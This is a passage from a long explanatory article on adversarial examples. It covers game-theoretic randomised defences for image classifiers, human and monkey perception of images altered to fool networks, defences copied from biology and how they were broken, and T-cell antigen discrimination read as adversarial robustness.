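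Pinot and colleagues rule this out by adding a small penalty, either for each image the attacker changes or for the size of the changes. The attacker then changes only inputs that can cross the threshold, moving harmful inputs from just above it to below it and harmless ones from just below it to above it. The designer's best reply is to reverse the classifier's answers near the threshold, and the attacker then needs a different attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists with either penalty. The proof assumes that there are two classes, that each can occur anywhere in the space of inputs, and that the attacker knows the classifier.

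They also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case loss, provided the attacker doesn't randomise. To build one, they trained a network adversarially, then trained a second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first. The system used the second network for a random 20% of images. The mixture classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly against a version of PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 80%, compared with 83% for adversarial training alone.

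In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both the classifier's designer and the attacker randomise. In their example, half of all inputs are harmless and lie at 0 on a line, a quarter are harmful and lie at −1, and the remaining quarter are harmful and lie at +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier flags everything below −½, and the other flags everything above ½. The attacker can make either classifier get every input wrong. If the designer tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker has to guess which way to move the harmless inputs and guesses wrong half the time, so the error rate falls to 75%. When the attacker also tosses a coin, neither side can gain by changing its odds.

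This is an equilibrium only if the designer is limited to those two classifiers, because one that flagged everything would be wrong only 50% of the time. The general theorem avoids this problem because it covers whatever set of classifiers the designer can choose from. Meunier and colleagues prove that the game has approximate mixed equilibria if the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, and exact ones under further conditions. But the theorem does not give a practical way to find an equilibrium among neural networks. The mixtures they trained improved robust accuracy by just over one percentage point, and training two networks took about four times as long as standard adversarial training.

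In later tests, much of the apparent gain from randomising disappeared. Pinot and colleagues had attacked their mixture using PGD with the average gradient of the two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this attack can miss changes that would succeed, even when the classifiers are linear. For instance, raising one input value might fool the first network while lowering it fools the second. The two gradients can then cancel, so the attack makes no change, although a change in either direction would succeed half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack takes the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's average accuracy. Under this attack, Pinot and colleagues' kind of mixture did worse than a single adversarially trained network for all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10.

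Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, retested both kinds of mixture and added their own. Their two attacks were versions of PGD that used different measures of loss:

| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | First attack | Second attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adversarially trained network | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Pinot and colleagues' method, two networks | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
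| Meunier and colleagues' method, four networks | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Xie and colleagues' method, four networks | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

The first attack used the same loss as Pinot and colleagues' training method, which made their mixture look better than it was. Xie and colleagues' mixture still beat a single network by 1.8 points, but that margin is also uncertain because both attacks adapt the gradient method that Dbouk and Shanbhag had criticised.

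Even a real gain from randomising may be less useful than the averages suggest. If an altered image fools only one of two equally likely networks, it succeeds half the time. An attacker who can submit it three times, with the network chosen afresh each time, succeeds at least once with probability 7/8. Keeping the same network for longer prevents this, but gives the attacker time to find out which one is in use.

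A robust classifier that adds random noise to its inputs can give different answers to the same image, but its designer may be able to avoid this. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that such a classifier can be replaced by a deterministic one that uses enough noise samples drawn in advance and performs almost as well against an attacker.

Pal and Vidal (2020) found a case in which the defender doesn't need to randomise. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, the attacker adds a small change to each image, and the defender adds another that must be the same for every image. If the boundary between the classes is flat near each image, a one-step gradient attack is a best reply to any defence. The defender's best reply is the change that protects the most images, and if several are equally good, choosing among them at random does no better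 than always using the same one. This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, because the defender here can only shift images, not redraw the boundary.

### Why networks have this weakness

Researchers disagree about why small changes fool networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on features that are useful but fragile, such as faint differences between images of cats and dogs. They altered training images slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, then labelled them as that class, so the labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary ones much better than chance, so the small alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

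A second explanation is that networks are trained on too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning to resist attacks can require far more examples than learning to classify ordinary images. Suppose the 3,072 numbers differ from 0.5 by 0.05 on average instead of 0.01. This is more than an attacker can change, so a robust classifier exists. But if each weight is set to the amount by which its number differs from 0.5 in a single photograph of a cat, the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time on ordinary photographs and less than 0.1% of the time under attack. Most of each weight is noise, which cancels out over an ordinary photograph, but an attacker can change each number in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. Averaging the weights over ten photographs raises accuracy under attack to about 94%.

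Real networks show signs of such a shortage. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which adversarially trained networks overfitted severely, doing much better on attacked images from their training data than on new ones.

The third explanation is geometric. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small region of errors can be close to almost every input. If photographs of cats vary independently in each of 3,072 numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, a typical photograph is a distance of 11.1 from the average one. If a classifier gets 1% of the photographs wrong, at least half of them lie within 0.47 of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% increases this distance only to 0.74. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018 about points on spheres in many dimensions.

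Real photographs are not scattered in this way, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and most combinations of pixel values look like static. Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 75%, so geometry can't make failure inevitable at the limits on pixel changes used there. If geometry were the whole explanation, it should apply to eyes as well as networks, which is one reason to test people and monkeys on altered images.

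The explanations are compatible, and the evidence favours a combination of the first two. Fragile features explain why defended networks lose accuracy on unaltered images. A shortage of data alone would not predict that loss if enough data could make a network both accurate and robust. The overfitting suggests that more data would help, but more data can't make a feature robust if the attacker can change that feature by more than the difference between the classes.

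## Human and monkey vision shown images built to fool machines

People can easily recognise most of the altered photographs that fool an ordinary network, but this is not a fair test of whether human vision is more robust, because the attacker designed the alterations by following the network's gradient. Nobody can calculate a gradient through a living brain. Animals have not faced such attacks during their evolution either. A bird has to cope with flies that resemble wasps, but not with changes chosen pixel by pixel to exploit its visual system. Human vision may be robust, or it may have weaknesses that nobody has had the means to find.

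Researchers therefore design changes on a stand-in, usually a neural network, and show the altered images to people or monkeys. The results give only a lower bound on the brain's vulnerability, since a change may fail because the stand-in was a poor copy of the brain. Attacks weaken even when transferred between networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed changes on ten networks at once. Networks from that group got the altered images wrong every time, but the attacks succeeded against two other networks only 57% to 89% of the time. A brain probably differs from the ten networks more than those two did.

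### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues made the networks more like an eye by adding a layer that blurred the image away from its centre, as the retina does. Thirty-eight people saw photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashing random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People make some mistakes at that speed even with unaltered images, so a small effect is easier to measure. The brain also has less time to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and the networks could not send such signals.

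Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit in tests of networks. People could see changes this large, so the changes might have caused mistakes just by spoiling the picture. As a control, the researchers flipped each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped changes had the same size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture, and they altered the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

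People were less accurate with the aligned change in 61 of 91 comparisons. Each comparison was between one person's accuracy in the two conditions, and most participants contributed more than one because they saw more than one pair of classes. For what appears to be the same data, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the aligned change than with the upside-down control (Cohen's d = 0.66).

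In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they saw an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and were asked whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the class the attacker had targeted more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The changes had therefore pushed people towards a particular answer as well as making the images harder to recognise.

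Elsayed and colleagues reported that their images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. They suggested that feedback within the brain might protect it, or that attacks designed on networks without feedback might not work on a brain that is using feedback. But when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 new people and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the aligned changes and 8.9% with the control. They acknowledged that changes this large may hide parts of the image that people need.

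### Unlimited time and smaller changes

Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments used changes of 2/255 to 16/255 and about 390 people each. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a named class. In one experiment, the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette, and one version might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The question was sometimes which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck, so a general preference for the sharper image could not produce the right answer to both.

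At the smallest size of change, 2/255, people chose the version that the attack predicted 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged across all four sizes, people chose it between 55% and 57% of the time. The effect was statistically reliable even at the smallest size, but it was a small bias in a forced choice rather than a wrong identification.

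The d′ measure used earlier for footballers shows how small the effect is. If a viewer gives each version a noisy score and picks the higher one, the difference between the scores has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The viewer picks the predicted version with probability Φ(d′/√2), so picking it 52% of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07. If an ordinary photograph of a cat lies 3 standard deviations from the point where the viewer would call it something else, a shift of 0.07 toward that point raises the error rate from 0.13% to 0.17%. In a direct test, people also made relatively few mistakes when naming single images with changes of 16/255.

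An average of 52% could also arise if 4% of the images always worked and the rest had no effect. Veerabadran and colleagues looked for such outliers in the omelette type of experiment and found no good evidence of them.

The design of a forced-choice task can also make people and networks appear to agree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate the labels machines gave a wide range of images, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this kind of agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, made easier by a short list of possible answers. When its experiments controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' image pairs are less open to this objection because both images in a pair come from the same photograph.

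Newer tests of people address guessing and disagreement. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with ten classes and a "Cannot tell" button. Without that button, someone who recognised 20% of the images and guessed the rest would appear to recognise 28%. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studies images of digits on which people disagree, a difference that group averages hide. It recruited 400 people but excluded 154 based on check questions. Random answers from inattentive participants dilute a small bias in such experiments.

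### Changes designed on robust networks

The effects are much larger when the stand-in is robust. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared image changes designed on an ordinary network with changes designed on adversarially trained ones. People recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Each change could have a total length of up to 30 in an image of 150,528 numbers, or about 20/255 per number if spread evenly.

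Changes generated with the ordinary network had little effect on people at this limit. With changes from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the attacker aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target class, within the same limit, had no such effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short exposure does not explain these results.

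Chosen changes to an image therefore affect both human vision and networks far more than random changes of the same size do. To have the same effect, the chosen changes had to be about twice as large for people as for a second network trained in the same way. The true gap may be smaller, because the changes shown to people were designed using a network and had to transfer to a brain.

These people were less clearly wrong. A limit on the total length of the change lets the attacker concentrate it in a few places and draw recognisable features there. If most viewers now see a dog, the image may have become a picture of a dog, just as erasing the bar of a 7 can produce a real 1. Elsayed and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping changes small enough that people with unlimited time would still see the original class. Gaziv and colleagues counted any answer other than the original label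 as an error.

It takes a much smaller change to an image to fool an ordinary network than to alter what people see. Geometry alone can't explain this difference, because it applies to eyes as well as networks.

### Attacking neurons in a monkey's brain

Recording from a brain allows researchers to improve the stand-in as they go. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They built a mathematical model of the sites from an adversarially trained network and repeated the following steps over six days:

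1. Run PGD on the model to find the changes that should most raise or lower each site's response.
2. Show the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each.
3. Refit the model to the responses.

The attack improved with practice. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest changes grew by a factor of 2.7. An experiment that stopped on the second day would therefore have greatly underestimated the neurons' sensitivity, and even the final estimate may be too low.

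For each site, Guo and colleagues calculated

sensitivity = average over images of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

where r is the site's response, δ is a change within the length limit, and σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images. Dividing by σ puts neurons and network units on the same scale. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained ones. The researchers could follow the exact gradient in the networks but not in the monkey, so a better attack on the monkey would only widen the second gap.

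Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.7. On average, a change of length 4 was enough to make a site respond to an image from its least preferred class as strongly as it normally did to images from its most preferred class. At length 10, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred classes.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, object that sensitive neurons do not imply fragile vision. Recognition may depend on many neurons together. If a decision averages 100 sites and an attack moves only one of them, by 3 standard deviations, the average moves by just 0.03 of a site's standard deviation. An attack aimed at the whole group might move the average much further, but Guo and colleagues designed each change for a single site.

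The experiment recorded the monkey's neurons but not what it perceived. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the changes did not fool the monkey, which is plausible but was not tested. A 2020 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, described by Veerabadran and colleagues, provides some behavioural evidence. Yuan's group fitted a network to face-selective neurons and used it to alter images towards a chosen class. Monkeys and people both responded as predicted, but the changes were not subtle.

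### Defences copied from the visual system

Guo and colleagues concluded that imitating primate neurons may not make networks more robust than adversarial training does. Engineers have nevertheless copied several features of the visual system, with mixed results.

The retina samples the centre of a scene densely and the edges sparsely. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) built this into a network that looks at each image from five fixation points and averages the results. Accuracy under attack rose by up to about 30 percentage points for changes of up to 0.02, or 5/255, with almost no loss on ordinary images. The attack took account of the defence by calculating gradients through the sampling step, and increasing it from 5 steps to 20 hardly altered the gain. On CIFAR-10, however, the defence did worse than adversarial training,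 and its accuracy was about zero for changes of 0.05.

Another approach replaces a network's first layer with a simulation of V1, the first area of the cortex to process images. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) describes the best-known version, VOneNet, in which this layer has fixed weights based on biology. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that the layer outperformed several conventional defences. However, *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports much higher robustness from using random noise and a wavelet transform, which separates coarse and fine detail, than from models based on primate data. The benefit of a V1-like layer may therefore have little to do with its likeness to a brain.

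Predictive feedback imitates the visual system's backward connections. Later layers predict the activity of earlier ones, and the network repeatedly adjusts itself to reduce its prediction errors. *Predify* (2021) added such feedback to two trained networks and reported better resistance to both noise and attacks. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) reported a further gain from combining feedback with adversarial training, though both papers' results come from the methods' own designers.

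Outside researchers have defeated other defences inspired by biology. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) describes a defence that imitates how a neuron's branches combine signals, and reports unprecedented robustness to some attacks on images of handwritten digits. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Brendel and Bethge found that the attacks had failed only because of limits on numerical precision, and that they worked once the calculations were stabilised.

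A later defence, called "ensemble everything everywhere", examines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. When its designers used the gradient to turn a blank image into a cat, cat-like features appeared, which seemed to show that the network relied on the same features as people. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255:

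| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD designed on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

The rule for combining predictions had masked the gradient, so an attack on a copy without that rule worked better than a direct attack. Zhang and colleagues concluded that arguments from human vision can help build intuition about a defence but are not trustworthy evidence of robustness. Attacks also need checking. A bug in the first version of the team's own test had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

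The same test is useful for judging a claim in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes oscillatory predictive learning, which uses artificial neurons that behave like coupled oscillators. Each neuron's state is a direction on a circle. The image and neighbouring neurons shift that direction over several updates, so if a few neurons are disturbed, the rest may correct them. Before learning the classes, the network is trained to predict one altered view of an image from another.

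Habibi and colleagues report 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised networks. This is slightly above the RobustBench record of 75.28%, although the tests differ. Training took about 1/358 as much computation as training one of the leading adversarially trained networks. Accuracy on ordinary images was 86.8%, well below the record holder's 93.6%.

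But changes designed on an ordinary network and transferred to the defended one reduced its accuracy to 70.6%. An attack that never uses the defended network's gradient should not beat one that does, so this is a warning sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues point to a different gradient-free attack that did worse than AutoAttack, as expected, but they concede that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the robust accuracy further. The oscillator network without predictive training did not show this warning sign, since its accuracy was 65.0% under AutoAttack and 67.1% under the transferred attack. Predictive training therefore added nearly 12 points under AutoAttack but only 3.5 under the transferred attack.

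The defence also depends heavily on how many dimensions each oscillator can move in. Increasing the number from two to four raised ordinary accuracy to 92.1% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two dimensions keep the neurons tightly coupled, so an attacker can't push them separately. Two dimensions may instead merely make the gradient harder to use.

An attack like Zhang and colleagues' could help decide between these explanations. The attacker would design changes on a simplified copy of the network, then average the gradient over more random starting states. Habibi and colleagues used 20 draws per step in AutoAttack and 5 in PGD, while Zhang and colleagues used up to 100. Even without that test, the transferred attack puts the network's robust accuracy at no more than about 70.6%, below the record.

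## T cells: a natural detector with adversarial inputs

A T cell's decision is simple enough to approximate with a short formula, whereas nobody can calculate an exact gradient through a monkey's brain. T cells are white blood cells that inspect other cells for signs of infection or cancer. Cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surfaces, and a cell infected by a virus also displays fragments of viral proteins. A T cell touches these fragments with its receptors, which differ from those of most other T cells. If the right fragments bind, the T cell responds, for example by killing the infected cell. An infection can spread if T cells fail to detect it, and responding to the wrong fragments can lead to an attack on healthy tissue.

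Foreign fragments may make up only one in 100,000 of those on display. According to Bourassa, Achar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment*, the best predictor of a T cell's response is the binding time τ, how long a fragment typically stays attached to the receptor. Foreign fragments stay attached only 10 to 100 times as long as some of the body's own. The T cell must therefore respond to a few fragments with a long binding time while ignoring a huge number with a shorter one.

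### Kinetic proofreading

In 1995, McKeithan proposed that T cells do this by kinetic proofreading, a mechanism that others had already suggested for copying DNA and building proteins. When a fragment binds, the receptor begins a series of N chemical steps. If the fragment falls off, the receptor starts over. Only a receptor that completes every step sends a signal.

If steps happen at a rate φ, the chance that the next one comes before the fragment falls off is φτ / (φτ + 1), and the chance of completing all N steps is this number to the power N. With four steps and a φ of 0.1 per second, a fragment with a binding time τ of 10 seconds completes them 6.25% of the time and one with a binding time of 1 second completes them 0.0068% of the time, so a tenfold difference in binding time produces about a 900-fold difference in signalling.

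That is still not enough, because if the body's own fragments outnumber foreign ones by 100,000 to one, they produce about 110 times as much signal in total. Seven steps would make the two signals roughly equal, but fewer than 1% of the foreign fragments would then complete them all. Altan-Bonnet and Germain (2005), in *Modeling T Cell Antigen Discrimination Based on Feedback Control*, point out that proofreading alone can discriminate well only by making the T cell slower or less sensitive.

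### Adding an inhibitory branch

Adaptive proofreading solves this problem by using the same chain of steps to inhibit the response. Receptors that reach an intermediate step, m, help to switch off an enzyme that every receptor in the cell needs for its last step. Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, write the cell's output as

T = Σ k·L·τ^N / Σ k·L·τ^m

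T is the cell's score. The sums run over the different kinds of fragment, L is the number of fragments of each kind, and k is the rate at which they bind. The numerator is the activating branch and the denominator is the inhibitory one. If there is only one kind of fragment, k and L cancel, which leaves τ^(N−m), so the score depends on how long the fragments bind but not on how many there are. The cell responds when T exceeds the value that fragments with a critical binding time would produce.

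Rademaker and colleagues found that N = 4 and m = 2 matched the shape of measured T-cell responses best. With those values, foreign fragments with a binding time of 10 seconds give an output of 100. The table shows what happens when other fragments join them, if all bind at the same rate:

| Binding time of added fragments | Output from these fragments alone | Output with one added per foreign fragment | Output with ten added per foreign fragment |
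|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 99 | 91 |
| 3 seconds | 9 | 92.5 | 57 |
| 6.5 seconds | 42 | 83 | 53 |
| 9 seconds | 81 | 91.5 | 83 |

Every addition lowers the output, even though the foreign fragments are all still there. A molecule that binds to a receptor is a ligand, and one that weakens the response to another ligand is an antagonist. With these values of N and m, the output is an average of τ² in which each fragment has a weight of k·L·τ². A fragment that binds for 1 second has a τ² far below the average but little weight, while one that binds for 9 seconds has a lot of weight but a τ² close to the average. The strongest antagonists here are therefore fragments that bind moderately well.

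An antagonist can lower the cell's output without silencing the cell. If the critical binding time is 4 seconds, silencing the cell requires bringing the output below 4², or 16. Fragments that bind for 6.5 seconds produce an output of 42 on their own, so no number of them can do this. An antagonist must bind for less than 4 seconds to silence the cell. The most efficient binding time is 2.8 seconds, and it takes about 130 such fragments to hide each foreign one.

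The simple formula assumes that there are always enough fragments to activate the inhibitory branch. To draw realistic curves, Rademaker and colleagues added a constant to the denominator, which makes inhibition weak when few receptors are occupied. With their values, 6 foreign fragments are enough to trigger a response on their own, but it takes 24 when they are mixed with 10,000 fragments that bind for 1 second, and 81 when those 10,000 bind for 3 seconds.

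A T cell can't avoid antagonism altogether if its response depends on the quality of the fragments and not on their quantity. When a cell at its threshold meets more fragments of exactly the same kind, its output stays the same, so the output must fall if the new fragments bind for slightly less time. Rademaker and colleagues cite a general proof of this for cells that treat all their receptors alike. The mechanism that prevents false alarms from the body's own fragments therefore also makes misses possible.

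Bourassa and colleagues suggest that proofreading steps may matter mainly because they reduce this side effect. A cell with an inhibitory branch needs hardly any proofreading to tell two kinds of fragment apart when only one kind is present at a time. But if inhibition starts as soon as a fragment binds, the body's own fragments inhibit the cell most, because they are so numerous. If inhibition starts after several proofreading steps, most of these fragments fall off too early to trigger it.

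### Antagonism in real T cells

Altan-Bonnet and Germain measured antagonism in mouse T cells that all had the same receptor. They displayed the fragments on cells that show few of their own, so they could control which fragments the T cells encountered. One fragment triggered a response at about 24 copies per displaying cell. Two variants, each with a single amino acid changed, triggered no response even at 100,000 copies. The original fragment bound for 31.5 seconds at room temperature, and the variants for 10.7 and 6.3 seconds.

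The researchers' detailed computer simulation predicted that a fragment just too weak to trigger a response would be a stronger antagonist than a much weaker one. To test this, they gave T cells 25 copies of the original fragment, with or without 30,000 copies of a variant. As predicted, the variant that bound for longer suppressed the response more. (The critical binding time in the simulation was 3 seconds, but this is for body temperature, at which fragments fall off sooner than at lower temperatures.) In the simulation, fragments that bound for less than 1 second barely activated the inhibitory branch, which may be why the body's own fragments don't paralyse T cells.

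The inhibitory enzyme in the simulation was SHP-1. Five days after activation, the ratio of SHP-1 to other signalling molecules in T cells was less than a tenth of its usual level, and the cells began to respond to the variant that bound for 10.7 seconds. When the researchers used a virus to make such cells produce more SHP-1, the cells stopped responding to the variant but still responded to the original fragment. T cells can therefore adjust their threshold by changing the amount of one enzyme, much as a reed warbler becomes stricter after seeing a cuckoo.

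Removing part of the receptor has a similar effect. Bourassa and colleagues describe mouse T cells whose receptors had only four of the usual ten segments on which the chemical steps take place. These receptors did not recruit SHP-1. The cells responded more strongly than normal T cells but were much worse at distinguishing strong fragments from weak ones.

Another review, *Mathematical models of TCR initial triggering*, also concludes that proofreading without feedback can't explain antagonism. The exact form of the inhibition is less certain. Bourassa and colleagues report that antagonism remained substantial after a hundredfold cut in the number of weakly binding fragments, which earlier versions of the theory could not reproduce. In the simple formula, reducing the antagonists from ten per foreign fragment to one per ten foreign fragments raises the lowest output they can cause from 46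 to 98, so antagonism nearly disappears. Bourassa and colleagues had to make the inhibition nonlinear to fit the data. François is an author of both this review and the paper that gives the simple formula, so the revision comes from within the same research programme.

### Where the match with gradient attacks is exact

Rademaker and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method, which changes every number in an image slightly in the most harmful direction, to the formula for T. In place of pixels, they used the binding rate k and binding time τ at each receptor. The correspondence is clearest when N = 1 and m = 0, because the output is then the average binding time, weighted by k. Its gradient at receptor i is

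∂T/∂τ_i = k_i / Σk

∂T/∂k_i = (τ_i − T) / Σk

An attacker lowers the output by shortening every binding time, reducing the binding rate of fragments that bind for longer than average, and raising the binding rate of those that bind for less time. An empty receptor counts as having a binding rate k and binding time τ of zero, so the attack fills it with a weakly binding fragment.

Suppose 300 fragments with k = 1 and τ = 1 are bound, another 30,000 receptors are empty, and no number may change by more than 0.01. The attack reduces the 300 binding times to 0.99 and fills the empty receptors with fragments whose k and τ are both 0.01. The output becomes

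(300 × 0.99 + 30,000 × 0.01 × 0.01) / (300 + 30,000 × 0.01) = 300 / 600 = 0.5

Changes of 0.01 have halved the output. In an image classifier, thousands of faint changes to pixels add up in the same way.

One detail, the binding time of the new fragments, doesn't follow from the gradient. An empty receptor's binding time has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero. Rademaker and colleagues give the new fragments a small binding time because a real fragment must have one. This choice hardly affects the result.

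This exact match applies to the version with N = 1 and m = 0, which, according to Rademaker and colleagues, corresponds to a proposed model of smell receptors, not T cells. With N = 4 and m = 2, the same attack lowers the output by only 2%, because the 30,000 weak fragments have almost no weight. For T cells, the comparison with image attacks is therefore an analogy. Both kinds of detector can miss a clear signal because of other inputs, but the most harmful inputs are different.

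The attackers also differ. Someone attacking a network can change every pixel at once, whereas a virus can't control what binds to each receptor. It mutates at random, and variants that T cells miss leave more copies. This process is closer to an attack that tries many images and keeps those that fool the network.

### Many weak inputs or a few near the threshold

Rademaker and colleagues also simulated an attack that follows the gradient in many small steps. They started with 3,000 foreign fragments that bound for about 3.5 seconds and 7,000 of the body's own, nearly all of which bound for less than 1 second. The critical binding time was 3 seconds. The attack could change only the binding times of the body's own fragments, and it stopped once the output fell below the threshold.

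When m was less than 2, the attack succeeded almost at once and barely changed the fragments. When m was greater than 2, the attack took 1,000 to 10,000 times as many steps. Most of the weakest fragments kept the same binding time, while a smaller group moved towards the critical binding time.

The reason is that a weak fragment's effect on the output is roughly proportional to τ^m. If m is 1, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.02 increases τ^m by 0.01. If m is 3, the same change increases it by only 0.000007. The curve is then so flat near zero that an attacker who follows the gradient makes almost no progress with the weakest fragments. The curve is steeper for fragments that already bind somewhat longer. The flatness is not gradient masking, because the weakest fragments really do have almost no effect on the output.

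A detector with a low m is therefore vulnerable to many weak inputs, while one with a high m is vulnerable to fewer inputs near the threshold. T cells seem to have a high m, since the strongest antagonists that Altan-Bonnet and Germain tested were close to triggering a response themselves. Rademaker and colleagues compare these fragments to ambiguous pictures. A noisy cell can easily misjudge a fragment that binds for almost the critical time, even when no other fragments are present. Similarly, the changes that fooled robust image networks could also change what people saw.

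### A filter for handwritten digits

To test whether this protection would work in a neural network, Rademaker and colleagues put a filter in front of a small one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The filter replaces each pixel value x, from 0 for black to 1 for white, with

x^N / (x^N + θ^N)

They used N = 5 and θ = 0.5. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.2, the filter reduces that value to 0.01. Lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.8 changes the filtered value by only 0.06. The filter removes most of a faint change to the background, as proofreading removes most of the effect of weakly binding fragments.

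They gradually blended a 7 into a 3 and plotted the network's score. Without the filter, the score changed steadily, and an attack with a limit of 0.2 shifted the whole curve so far that the network classified a clear 7 as a 3. With the filter, the score stayed nearly level until about the halfway point, where the digit also became ambiguous to a person, and then changed quickly. The attack had little effect on this curve.

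This very small demonstration used a network with one hidden layer of four artificial neurons and only two classes. The results are score curves and example images, with no table of robust accuracy to compare with other defences.

The filter also works best on images like these, in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. It magnifies changes to grey pixels, so raising a value from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the filtered value by 0.34 instead of 0.2. Photographs contain many grey pixels, and an adaptive attacker could concentrate on them, which would be analogous to using antagonists with binding times near the critical one.

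Rademaker and colleagues next tried an attack that turned individual pixels fully black or white, starting with those that affected the score most. They also strengthened the defence by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours. In the examples they show, the altered digits are hard for people to read. A 0 on its way to becoming a 1 looked like the Greek letter φ, and a 6 on its way to becoming a 9 looked like a 5.

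They take this as a sign of robustness, since an attacker who has to make a digit ambiguous has not found a hidden weakness. But they chose examples in which the attack had to change about 20 or more of the 784 pixels. Changing a single pixel sometimes fooled their networks, and they set those cases aside as uninformative because they expected that the digits were already close to the boundary. The examples therefore show what some successful attacks look like, but not how often the defence works.

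### Do viruses and tumours exploit antagonism?

A fragment of the body's own protein can be an antagonist without being a deceptive input, because nothing benefits from its effect, whereas a virus or a tumour would benefit from antagonising T cells. Rademaker and colleagues discuss the possibility that HIV variants use antagonism to hide from T cells, and cite 1990s studies reporting that naturally occurring variants can antagonise the T cells that kill infected cells.

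This makes the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that antagonism helps HIV spread within a patient. A mutation can also hide a virus by making its fragments bind too briefly to trigger a response. Antagonism gives the virus a further advantage only if the same T cell also meets fragments that would otherwise trigger it, perhaps on a cell infected with both the old and new variants.

Antagonists may also be common by chance. In preliminary modelling, Bourassa and colleagues estimated that up to 60% of the fragments that differ by one amino acid from a triggering fragment are antagonists. If that is right, researchers should expect many antagonistic variants of HIV even if selection has not favoured antagonism. Better evidence of selection would be that antagonistic variants spread faster in patients than variants whose fragments don't bind at all.

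The evidence from tumours is less direct. Mutations in a tumour produce new fragments, some of which T cells can recognise. Rademaker and colleagues cite an observation that drugs which block inhibitory signals to T cells work better against tumours with weakly recognisable fragments. They suggest that these fragments had been acting as antagonists until the drug removed the inhibition. But such a drug might also help T cells respond to weak fragments that had never been antagonists.

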